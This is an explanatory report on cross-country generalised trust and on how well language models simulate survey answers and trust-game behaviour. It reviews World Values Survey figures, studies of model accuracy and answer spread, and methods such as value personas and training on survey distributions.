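*Generalised trust* is the belief that most people, including strangers, are trustworthy. The best-known measure comes from the World Values Survey, which has collected answers from over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981 (Policy Institute at King's College London, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). Respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and needing "to be very careful" in dealing with people. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories (GESIS, *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*).

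The share of people who choose the first statement varies greatly between countries. The first four figures below come from the institute's *UK public among most trusting in world*, and the rest come from Our World in Data (2024), which combines the survey with its European counterpart.

| Country | Share who say most people can be trusted |
|---|---|
| Norway | 72% |
| China | 64% |
| Sweden | 63% |
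| United Kingdom | 46% |
| France and Italy | about 26% |
| Colombia and Peru | about 5% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much. For example, Our World in Data's *Agree "Most people can be trusted"* (2025) includes people who don't know or don't answer in the total, which slightly lowers the share who agree. But such details can't explain the 67-point gap between Norway and Peru.

The share of people who say that most people can be trusted also changes over time. In Britain, it rose from 29% in 1999 to 46% in 2022. Among Britons born before 1945, it rose from 39% to 56% between 2018 and 2022. A model that relies on older text could easily give a figure many points too low. The eighth wave of the survey began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The results will allow tests on answers that are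 missing from many models' training data.

Researchers disagree about how comparable the shares are, because respondents in different places may think of different people when asked about "most people". A villager may think of neighbours and relatives, and a city dweller of strangers on a train. They could give different answers even if they trust neighbours equally and strangers equally. Answers to other questions in the survey suggest that this matters. In the UK, 52% of people trust those they meet for the first time, the third-highest share among the 24 countries that the Policy Institute at King's College London compared, behind Sweden and Norway. If that comparison included China, at most 52% of Chinese respondents trusted people they had just met, although 64% said that most people can be trusted.

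Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel examined the problem in 2011 with data from 51 countries. In most of them, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's own circle, which supports the usual reading of the question. But the phrase covered a narrower group of people in Confucian countries and a wider group in rich ones, and some countries' ranks changed considerably when the researchers adjusted for this.

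The second statement is also a problem, because people can be careful and still trust others. In the UK, 84% of people trust those of another nationality, yet only 46% say that most people can be trusted. A model could therefore correctly predict the 64% figure for China and still be wrong about how Chinese people treat strangers.

### Ranking countries

A model may rank countries correctly by trust but get the levels wrong. Suppose it predicts that 50% of Norwegians, 45% of Britons and 40% of Peruvians trust most people. The order is right, but the estimate is 22 points too low for Norway and 35 points too high for Peru. Reproducing how much people within a country disagree is a third task.

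Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested all three with 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Three of the questions concern trust in people. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how trustworthy most people are, how much they try to be fair and how helpful they are. Wang took 685 respondents from each country, gave a model 20 details about each one, such as age, education and income, and had the model answer as that person. The two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024 and are very small by current standards.

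To test how well the models ranked countries, Wang calculated the correlation between each model's 30 country averages and the real ones for each question. A negative correlation means the model tends to rank countries backwards. Qwen, the better of the two models, had a median correlation of 0.44 across questions. It did best on trust in institutions, with 0.82 for the police and similar results for parliament and the legal system. Its correlation was negative on 11 questions, but none was about trust in people.

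The backwards rankings came from the way the answers were numbered. Ten of the 11 questions used a scale that ran against the direction of the question, with a low number meaning strong agreement, for example. The prompt gave only the range of numbers, and the model apparently treated high numbers as agreement. When Wang labeled both ends of the scale, the median correlation on a set of 22 questions rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. The three questions about trust in people had labels from the start. Researchers who use unlabeled scales could easily conclude that a model has a country's attitudes backwards when it has only misread the scale.

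The country's name produced almost all of the model's success. Given only a respondent's sex, age and year of birth, Qwen had a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone did equally well. Giving the model all 20 details made the ranking slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.44.

Wang ranked countries about as well without a language model. Predicting each country's average from its neighbours' averages gave a median correlation of 0.55, or 0.62 when the prediction also used national income.

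### Estimating levels

The neighbours' average estimated levels much more accurately than Qwen overall, and on 41 of the 42 questions. Its typical error was 5.6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18% for Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 10, those are errors of about 0.6 and 1.8 points. However, the neighbours' average needs recent surveys from neighbouring countries, which are easier to find in Europe than in many other regions.

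Qwen also underestimated the differences between countries. Its predicted averages varied only 28% as much as the real ones. If a model shrank the differences in the trust table by the same proportion, the 67-point gap between Norway and Peru would fall to about 19 points.

Newer models also understate how far countries differ. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) placed answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular their values are and by whether people put more weight on survival or on self-expression. When Gemma was answering as a typical human, its answers fell among those of the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country in the prompt moved its answers towards that country, but not far enough. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou,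 Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 gave answers closer to those of Western, rich and democratic countries than four other models did, including GPT-4.

This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that models exaggerate differences between groups. Their clearest examples come from within the United States, where political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in models' answers. They also report exaggerated differences between countries, but that evidence is weaker because models answered for only about 90 respondents per World Values Survey question. If those respondents came from all 63 countries, most countries had just one or two, so chance differences between individuals would look like differences between countries. The human figures come from the full survey and don't have this problem.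 Chance can't account for the American result, because with seven political groups and about 100 respondents it would explain only about 6% of the variation.

Models may therefore exaggerate differences between political groups within a country and understate differences between countries. Because models are known to stereotype, someone might shrink the differences in a forecast of national trust levels, but this could make the forecast less accurate.

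### Disagreement within a country

Scoring models by how many individual answers they get right favors models that ignore disagreement. In Norway, a model that always answered that most people can be trusted would be right 72% of the time, while predicting no disagreement. A model that gave this answer for a random 72% of people and the cautious answer for the rest would match the split in the population exactly, but it would be right about individuals only 0.72² + 0.28², or 60%, of the time. In Peru, always giving the cautious answer would be right about 95% of the time.

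Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured both accuracy and spread using 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from twelve countries. The prompt described each respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, involvement in the community and general values, and the model answered one question as that person. The six test questions were about

- the importance of family
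- whether men make better political leaders than women
- confidence in religious institutions
- confidence in the government
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife.

None of these is the question about trusting most people. Each respondent's answer to that question was already in the persona, as a phrase such as "generally trusting of others". Ziaei also trained some models on answers to 15 other questions, including how much people trust their family, their neighbours and people they know personally. The results below therefore show how well models predict confidence in institutions and several other attitudes, but not how well they predict generalised trust.

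The dispersion ratios in the table are averages over countries and questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **No survey training** | | |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 |
| Tulu 3 70B, first stage | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 50.7% | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B, third stage | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.8% | 0.69 |
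| Tulu 3 70B, second stage | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| **Trained on survey answers** | | |
| Tulu 3 70B, preference pairs | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, preference pairs | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, example answers | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reward for exact answers | 38.6% | 0.70 |

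Giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of country, would be right 52.6% of the time. In the table, GPT-4o is the only model without survey training that did better, by 0.2 points, although Ziaei writes that every model did. Giving each country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, but that figure is slightly too high because the same answers are used to choose the guesses and to score them. No model reached it. The best one, Tulu 3 trained on survey answers, closed half of the gap between the two baselines but lost half of the spread in human answers.

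In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the best model only tied with a demographic lookup table on the American survey. A standard logistic regression using the same details predicted 62.2% of answers correctly, about three points better than either. That average covers ten questions, one of which is about generalised trust, and the World Values Survey part of the benchmark leaves that question out.

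#### Where the spread disappears

In the Tulu models, the spread shrinks during the first stage of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model, which had learned only to predict text, and published a version after each stage of post-training. The first stage, which trained the model on examples of instructions and good responses, cut the dispersion ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than one point. The later stages, which used preferences between answers and then rewards for verifiably correct ones, barely changed the spread.

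The base model's answers were more spread out than people's, but its distributions were closer to the human ones than those of any other model in the table. The base model cannot hold a conversation, so Ziaei gave it a text to complete, while the other models received a chat prompt. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change of prompt.

On average, the five WEIRD countries lost less spread than the other seven. In the base model, the average ratio was about the same for both groups, at 1.21 for the WEIRD countries and 1.22 for the others. It fell to 0.81 and 0.43 after the first stage, and to 0.76 and 0.33 after training on survey answers. The next table shows seven of the twelve countries for the Tulu model trained on survey answers. The last column gives the ratio for a perfect guesser that knew only each persona and had to give one best estimate for it.

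| Country | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Ratio for a perfect guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The model was more accurate for Nigeria than for the United Kingdom, even though it reproduced only 11% of the spread of Nigerian answers. Nigeria would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, but a system that relied on the simulation would be unprepared for Nigerians who disagree with the majority.

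Even the perfect guesser's ratio is far below 1, because people with the same persona often give different answers. The British ratio of 0.87 was therefore too high. The model's answers varied more than twice as much as the personas could justify, so much of that variation did not correspond to real differences between the people described. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model's answers varied too little and did not reflect differences that could be predicted from the personas.

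Wang's results also show that variation in a model's answers can be mostly noise. Within each country, Qwen's answers varied about 60% as much as people's, but Wang reran the same prompts and found that 95% of this variation was random. The correlation between the model's answers and those of respondents within a country averaged 0.03, and it was 0.04 for the group of questions that includes the three on trust in people. A regression using five demographic details typically reached a correlation of 0.21.

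Some of the lost variation in Ziaei's test comes from a question with a strong moral norm. The trained Tulu model answered that beating one's wife is never justifiable for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o also showed no variation. Most people give that answer, but the Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Tulu's dispersion ratio was 0.97 for confidence in religious institutions but 0.47 for confidence in the government, so the ratio for one kind of trust can't be used to estimate the ratio for another.

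### Personas built from values

Supporters of simulated surveys can blame these failures on poor personas. Age and education are weak clues to what someone thinks, so personas might work better if they described people's values directly. Abels and colleagues tested this by sampling real respondents from a country and turning each person's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into short descriptions. For each persona, the model gave a probability for every possible answer to a new question, and the researchers averaged these across personas.

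The test covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and ten places chosen mostly for their extreme positions on the map. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answer better than demographic personas or the country's name did. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear less in the training data. Eight of the 35 test questions were about confidence in institutions, but generalised trust is one of the ten questions behind the map, so here too it was an input.

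Value personas therefore improve the estimated level, but they require individual answers from the target country. The sample can be small, because most of the gain came from the first few personas. Someone who has to run a small survey anyway could add the question of interest to it, so the method is most useful when an existing survey left that question out. Abels and colleagues compared the method only with other prompts, so it is unclear whether it would predict better than an average of neighbours like Wang's.

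The answers still varied too little, so the researchers added a correction that widens the distribution without changing its average. If the model gives probability pₖ to the answer with value rₖ, the corrected probability qₖ is

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ).

A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution. This usually shifts the average too, so β is set to shift it back. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64% to the answers 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2.6. Setting T to 2 changes the probabilities to about 13%, 36% and 51%, which lowers the average to 2.38. Applying the second factor then changes them to about 6%, 28% and 66%, which restores the average to 2.6 but leaves the spread slightly wider than at the start.

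The researchers chose T using human answers to the other questions, and the spread of the corrected distributions was much closer to that of human answers. But the correction can't improve forecasts for the World Values Survey's trust question, which has only two answers. With two answers, the average determines both shares, so a correction that preserves the average leaves the forecast unchanged.

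### Training on survey results

Researchers can also train a model on the shares themselves. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with seven open models, using World Values Survey results for 150 questions in 46 countries. They adjusted each model to bring its probabilities for the answer options closer to the real shares. They then tested each model on countries or questions it had not seen, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match.

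Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score from 0.61 to 0.82. The model scored higher on familiar questions in new countries (about 0.88 for African countries) than on new questions (about 0.78). The researchers drew their training data from the block of questions that includes the trust question, so a trained model asked about trust in a new country would probably have been trained on answers to that question from 46 other countries.

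When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with a random one, the trained model still scored 0.79 and kept about four-fifths of its gain from training, which suggests that it had mainly learned how people in general answer such questions. The predictions of all the models also varied less between countries than the human answers did, both before and after training. Training on distributions, which required a large international survey, brought the overall shares closer to the human ones but did much less to distinguish one country from another.

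The reward given during training can also sharply reduce the spread of a model's answers. Ziaei rewarded Qwen 3.5 9B for each answer in proportion to how common it was among people in the same country. The most common answer always received the highest reward, so the model could maximize its reward by giving that answer every time. The dispersion ratio fell to 0.21.

### Restoring the spread afterwards

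Raising the temperature of the trained Tulu model from 0 to 1, which should make its answers more random, changed only 3.7% of them and raised the dispersion ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei then mixed two models, taking about 95% of the answers from Tulu and the rest from Qwen 3.5 9B, which had no survey training. On the answers set aside for this test, the dispersion ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. The average distance from the human distributions fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. In Nigeria, the dispersion ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

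Mixing needs no human answers once the proportions are chosen, but Ziaei used about 2,000 to choose them, on top of the 100,000 used to train Tulu. It is also doubtful that the added variation resembles real disagreement, because Qwen was right only 18.5% of the time on the question about wife-beating and 9.9% of the time on the one about homosexuality. Replacing a few of Tulu's answers with random ones would also make the population look more varied.

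Asking a model for a distribution of answers requires no survey data. Ziaei had GPT-4o state the probability of each answer for each persona, then drew one answer per persona from those probabilities. This reduced the model's average distance from the human distributions from 0.63 to 0.57. The dispersion ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, so the answers went from varying too little to varying too much. On the question about wife-beating, the spread had been zero and now nearly matched the human spread. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, it was twice the human spread.

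Chen and colleagues saw a larger improvement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the World Values Survey. The model's gap from the human answers fell from 0.274 when it gave single answers to 0.037 when it stated probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference). This result pools all 63 countries, so it can't show whether the model got individual countries right.

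## Do models know how trust and sharing games are played in different societies?

Predicting survey answers helps to predict behaviour only if people act in line with their answers. Economists have tested this with games in which players can share money, or entrust it to someone who may keep it. The results suggest that a model could perfectly predict how people in every country answer the trust question and still be wrong about how they play the games.

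### Four games

- **Dictator game.** One player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say.
- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes how to divide the money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.
- **Trust game.** A sender decides how much money to pass to a recipient. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the recipient decides how much to return.
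- **Public goods game.** Each member of a group decides how much to put in a shared pot, which benefits the group at the contributor's expense.

Players who cared only about their own money, and expected the same of everyone else, would give nothing in the dictator game, offer almost nothing in the ultimatum game, send nothing in the trust game and contribute nothing in the public goods game. Real players are usually more generous, for reasons that differ between the games. A dictator's gift depends only on the dictator's own preferences. In the ultimatum game, a proposer also has to guess which offers the other player would reject, and a sender in the trust game has to guess how much the other player will return.

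James Cox separated trust from generosity in a 2004 experiment. People given $10 sent an average of $6.0 in the trust game, but only $3.6 when the recipient could not return anything. About $2.4 of the average transfer therefore seems to depend on the hope of getting money back, and the rest may be generosity. A forecaster who treats the whole transfer as trust would overestimate how much people rely on one another.

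### Does survey trust predict play?

The best-known evidence that broad survey questions about trust do not predict behaviour in trust games comes from *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000). The researchers surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, 196 of whom played a trust game a few weeks later. Each sender met the recipient and could then send up to $15, which the experimenters doubled. None of the ten versions of the broad questions they tried correlated significantly with the amount sent. Questions about past behaviour, such as lending money to friends or leaving a door unlocked, did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.22.

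An index of the standard trust questions did have a correlation of 0.34 with the amount that recipients gave back. People who said that others could be trusted were apparently more trustworthy themselves. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out a weak link between the survey answers and the amount sent.

The result may also depend on which players start with money. In the Harvard version, only the sender did, so some students may have sent money simply because it seemed fair to share it. *Measuring trust* (Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the Harvard result with the same rules. When both players started with money, as in the original trust game, survey answers were significantly correlated with the amounts people sent.

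Comparisons between countries support the survey question. Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) collected 162 trust game experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Using data from such experiments, their *How much should we trust the World Values Survey trust question?* found that survey trust was positively correlated with the amount sent and unrelated to the amount returned, the opposite of the Harvard pattern. Both findings could be correct. Students at one university deal with much the same people, so differences in their answers may mostly reflect their own character, while differences between countries may reflect how people in each country expect strangers to behave.

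That reading fits *Understanding Trust*, in which Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales argue that the amount sent depends on both beliefs and preferences, while the survey question mostly measures beliefs. *On the Interpretation of World Values Survey Trust Question* (2016) reports an experiment in India, where survey trust is low, that also found the question measures expectations about others.

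#### Why perfect survey forecasts would not be enough

Even a forecaster who knew exactly what people expect of one another could not predict play without knowing the rules. Suppose the experimenter multiplies each dollar sent by *m*, and the sender expects to get back a share *r* of the result. Each dollar sent then returns *mr* dollars on average, so sending makes money if

m × r > 1.

If researchers in two countries used different rules, a difference in play could come from the rules, and a model could wrongly attribute it to culture. For example, a sender who expects the recipient to return 40% of the multiplied money expects $1.20 back for each dollar sent if the experimenter triples the money, but only $0.80 if the experimenter doubles it, as at Harvard. Two senders who care only about money should therefore play differently under these two rules, even if they have the same beliefs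 and give the same survey answers. Experiments vary in many such details. According to the 2011 meta-analysis, people send significantly different amounts depending on whether the experimenter pays everyone or a random selection, and on whether the partner is real or simulated. The size of the multiplier also significantly affects how much recipients return.

How people play also depends on who the other player is. At Harvard, recipients returned less to senders of a different race or nationality. Of the 12 recipients who returned nothing, 11 were paired with a sender of a different race. The survey question asks about "most people", so it can't measure how a respondent treats a particular kind of partner.

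In *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, Lin and Gelfand object to both the survey question and the trust game. The survey question concerns unspecified people, and the usual trust game pairs anonymous strangers for a single round. They argue that people in many societies build trust through lasting relationships and mutual obligations, which neither measure captures. More than 68% of the studies in the 2011 meta-analysis used samples from North America or Europe, which have 17% of the world's population. People in African countries sent less than North Americans in those games, but this doesn't show that they would trust a regular trading partner less. On this view, agreement between the survey and the game is weaker evidence than it looks, because both could have the same bias.

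In public goods games, players also react to one another, which a question about trust does not measure. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran one with students in 16 cities (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). When players could pay to fine one another, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens. In some cities, players often fined people who had contributed more than they themselves had, which discouraged generosity. Such fines were more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker.

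This complicates Teo's finding that some small Qwen models fined generous players. The Swiss students in Teo's comparison data behaved differently, but the models' behaviour would have been less unusual in Athens. A simulation can therefore get one population wrong by behaving like another, and only a comparison across several places would show whether its behaviour changes with the population it is simulating.

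### Forecasting how much people give

In most research on models and sharing games, the models play the games themselves. Their choices vary too much from model to model to predict what people do. In *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some models stayed close to the selfish benchmark, others imitated human preferences for fairness, and others offered the other player more than half of the money.

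Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and the early chatbots Bard and Bing can predict people's choices in dictator games. They collected 106 sets of instructions from experiments in 12 countries, together with what the participants did. None of the models met the benchmark, but the two GPT models correctly identified the main types of behaviour, which are keeping everything, avoiding inequality and giving everything away. Both consistently predicted too few selfish people and too many altruistic ones. The paper's abstract doesn't give the size of these errors.

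Predicting how much a population gives requires knowing both the types of player and how common each type is. Suppose that 40% of people keep all of their $10, 50% give half and 10% give everything. The average gift is $3.50. A model that correctly described these three types but put their shares at 25%, 50% and 25% would predict $5.00, which is 43% too high.

The error concerns how much people care how much money others get, not what dictators expect others to do, because recipients in a dictator game have no say. Concern for others' money also affects how people play the other three games. A forecaster who made the same mistake in a trust game would probably expect recipients to return more than they do.

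The experiments took place in 12 countries, but their instructions also differed, so a model could predict some of the variation from the instructions alone. To test for cultural knowledge, researchers would need experiments that used the same instructions in several countries.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old, and newer models may have less of this optimistic bias. When Huang and colleagues asked 2026 models to state how human choices are distributed in games, the models came fairly close. But the scores are averaged across games, so they don't show how well the models did on sharing games.

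### Synthetic members of small-scale societies

Forecasts would be especially valuable for societies that economists can rarely visit. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) built *synthetic cultural agents* for six small-scale societies. For each one, a program searched Google for "What characterizes the (name) tribe?", copied text from the top results and selected the most relevant passages. A language model turned these into a profile of the society's way of life, economy, kinship, politics and values. The researchers then gave the profile to ChatGPT 3.5 and told it to answer as a representative member of the society.

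The agents played the dictator and ultimatum games with stakes worth a day's wage. They answered yes or no to every split from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, instead of choosing an amount. The researchers repeated each task 100 times per society.

The agents' answers varied significantly between societies. Their answers for the Machiguenga of Peru and the Tsimané of Bolivia, who cooperate mainly within families, were more self-interested than those for the Aché of Paraguay, hunter-gatherers who share their catch equally. González Bonorino and colleagues say this matches what anthropologists have observed, and that the agents' answers qualitatively resemble those of real people where data exist.

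The agreement is hard to interpret because the material given to the agents may have included the answers. According to the paper, the table shows which experiments researchers had already run.

| Society | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Yes | Yes |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | Yes | Yes |
| Orma (Kenya) | Yes | Yes |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | No | Yes |
| Aché (Paraguay) | No | Yes |
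| Yanomami (Venezuela and Brazil) | No | No |

A web search for one of the first five societies could easily find a description of its experiments, and ChatGPT's training data may have included such descriptions. Even without the experimental results, a profile stating that people share food equally strongly suggests that they will play generously. The model might then be applying a written description sensibly, which is useful but much easier than working out how a society plays from indirect evidence.

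As a dictator and as a proposer, the Yanomami agent played more selfishly than the other agents, but it often rejected low offers. This specific prediction is surprising because the paper describes the Yanomami as valuing equitable distribution. There were no human results for the Yanomami, so the agent could not have copied them, but nobody can check its prediction either. For a fairer test on the other societies, researchers could remove every passage about experiments from the profiles, then compare the agents' predictions with a baseline that ranks societies only by how much their ethnographies mention sharing.

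How the model was questioned also limits the comparison. A person in a dictator game chooses one split, while an agent can accept several, so how often it accepts a split doesn't estimate the share of people who would choose it. And 100 answers from one profile show how much ChatGPT's answers vary, which may be a poor measure of how much the Hadza differ from one another. The significance tests show that the profile affects the model's answers, but not that the effect matches the human difference. With enough repetitions, even a tiny effect would be significant.

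The researchers present the agents as a way to generate hypotheses and refine experiments before fieldwork, not as a replacement for it. This use is reasonable because a wrong prediction at that stage does little harm. They also got comparable results using GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for the decisions, although newer models might do better.

### A simulated Global Preference Survey

The *Global Preference Survey*, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, covers 80,337 people in 76 countries. It measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and reciprocity (the tendency to return favours and punish unfairness). Several questions resemble the games above. For example, respondents report how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received a certain amount of money, and how willing they are to punish unfair treatment at a cost to themselves.

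Researchers repeated the survey with seven models between August 2024 and October 2025. They described each real respondent to the model by age, gender, region, country and self-assessed cognitive skills, mostly in the language of the original interview. They asked each question separately, so that the model couldn't refer to its earlier answers. They also surveyed one model, GPT-4o mini, entirely in English.

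To see whether the models captured differences between individuals, the researchers calculated the correlation between simulated and real answers within each of 74 countries. If the simulated answers contained no information about individuals, about half of these correlations would be positive by chance. On average, 99% were positive for risk-taking and 97% for patience. The next table shows the percentages for altruism and trust.

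| Model | Altruism | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini, in English | 96% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 22% |

The altruism results are weaker than they sound. With 1,000 respondents in a country, a true correlation of only 0.05 would come out positive about 94% of the time, although it would explain just 0.25% of the variation between people. The counts show that the models usually had the direction right, but they don't measure how large the differences were. They also cover only differences between people in the same country, so a model could do well here and still rank countries badly.

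For trust, GPT-4o and both Gemini models were wrong about the direction in roughly three-quarters of countries. This is much worse than chance, so they must have linked trust to age, gender, region or cognitive skills in ways that mostly don't match real respondents' answers. Newer or larger models were not reliably better, since the old GPT-3.5 Turbo was right in the highest percentage of countries. The question was whether people "have only the best intentions", which is a stronger claim than that most people can be trusted, so the result may not carry over to the World Values Survey.

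Some of the large gap between GPT-4o mini's two rows may come from a programming error rather than from language. In the first run, the program treated an answer of 0 as missing and repeated the question until the model gave another number. The trust question used a scale from 0 to 10, so this removed the least trusting answers. The researchers corrected the error before the English run.

Published results could have helped the models predict country averages, since the original data have been public for years. The models are much less likely to have memorised individual respondents' answers, and their poor results for trust suggest that they didn't.

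### When simulated players do not do what the model predicts

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether models' predictions of how different people play a trust game match the models' own simulations of those people. They used Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 27B. They first asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness to experience affect the amount a sender passes on. The model then played the sender as 50 different personas, each starting with $10 and told that any money sent would be tripled.

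The researchers compared the predicted order of groups with the simulated order, for example whether older people sent more than younger ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They also compared the share of the variation in amounts sent that each trait explained. When the models predicted the amounts in dollars, the typical rank correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama model and 0 for the smaller one.

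The models generally predicted that traits would matter more than they did in the simulation. In all three models, the share of variation explained by openness was about 55 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the simulation. The models predicted that open-minded people would behave very differently from others, but the open-minded players they simulated behaved much like the others. Explaining the trust game before asking about interpersonal trust did not make the predictions more consistent with the simulated behaviour.

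Some of the rank correlations are less informative than they look. For a trait with only two values, such as being a US citizen or not, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so a small chance difference can flip it from one to the other. With 50 personas, chance could also change the order of groups that send similar amounts. The overestimate for openness is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

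Mannekote and colleagues also tried to make the simulations follow a stated belief. Giving a model its own predictions before it played improved consistency for some models, but imposing a different belief tended to reduce it. So if a simulation has the wrong relationship between age and trust, telling the model the right one might not fix it. In games with several rounds, predictions of their own simulated choices tended to become less accurate the further ahead the models predicted.

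None of these comparisons involved human players, so they can't show whether the predictions or the simulated choices were more accurate. A model could be consistent across the two tasks and wrong about people in both. But if its predictions and simulated choices differ on which group sends more, at least one of them is wrong, and a researcher can find this out without running an experiment on people.

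Simulations can also produce the right choice for the wrong reason. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play as 53 personas and compared the results with Cox's experiment. The middle column shows the average amount sent from $10, and the last column shows what senders gave when the recipient couldn't return any money.

| | Trust game | No return possible |
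|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 |
| GPT-4 personas | $6.9 | $6.3 |

GPT-4 sent significantly more money in the trust game than when it could expect none back, and Xie and colleagues conclude from this that it anticipates reciprocity much as people do. But the difference was only $0.60, a quarter of the difference among people. The simulated players were about as generous as real ones in the trust game, mostly because they gave money away whether or not they could expect any back. In a society where people send money only when they expect a return, such a simulation would badly overestimate giving to people who can't repay. The generosity is also consistent with the forecasts by GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which included too many altruists.

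Chatbots differ more from people when they have to react to another player. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), by Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, queried between November 2023 and January 2024, with 82 women who had taken part in an experiment on testosterone. In a single round, the chatbots sent amounts similar to people's. They differed more in how much they returned and in how they played over several rounds, where their reactions to the other player seemed random.

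A one-word persona affected the chatbots' play more than the choice of model or game did. When told to play as a selfish person, all three chatbots sent and returned less than the human comparison group, the roughly 30% of women who had given less than a tenth of their money in a dictator game. A simulated society with the right share of "selfish" players would therefore be less cooperative than the real one.

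### Language and the size of the numbers

Simulating a country often means translating the prompt. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, with all the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, for a total of 10,000 games.

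Multiplying every payoff by the same number substantially changed how often the models cooperated, even though it doesn't change the best responses or the equilibrium. Some models cooperated more and others less, and the effect depended strongly on the language. At the smallest scales, where no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative.

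Some of the language effect may come from the translations. The payoffs were penalties to be minimised, but the Chinese and Arabic instructions were to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts. They also had no human players to compare with, so even with perfect translations they couldn't have shown that a model cooperating more in Vietnamese had learned something about Vietnam.

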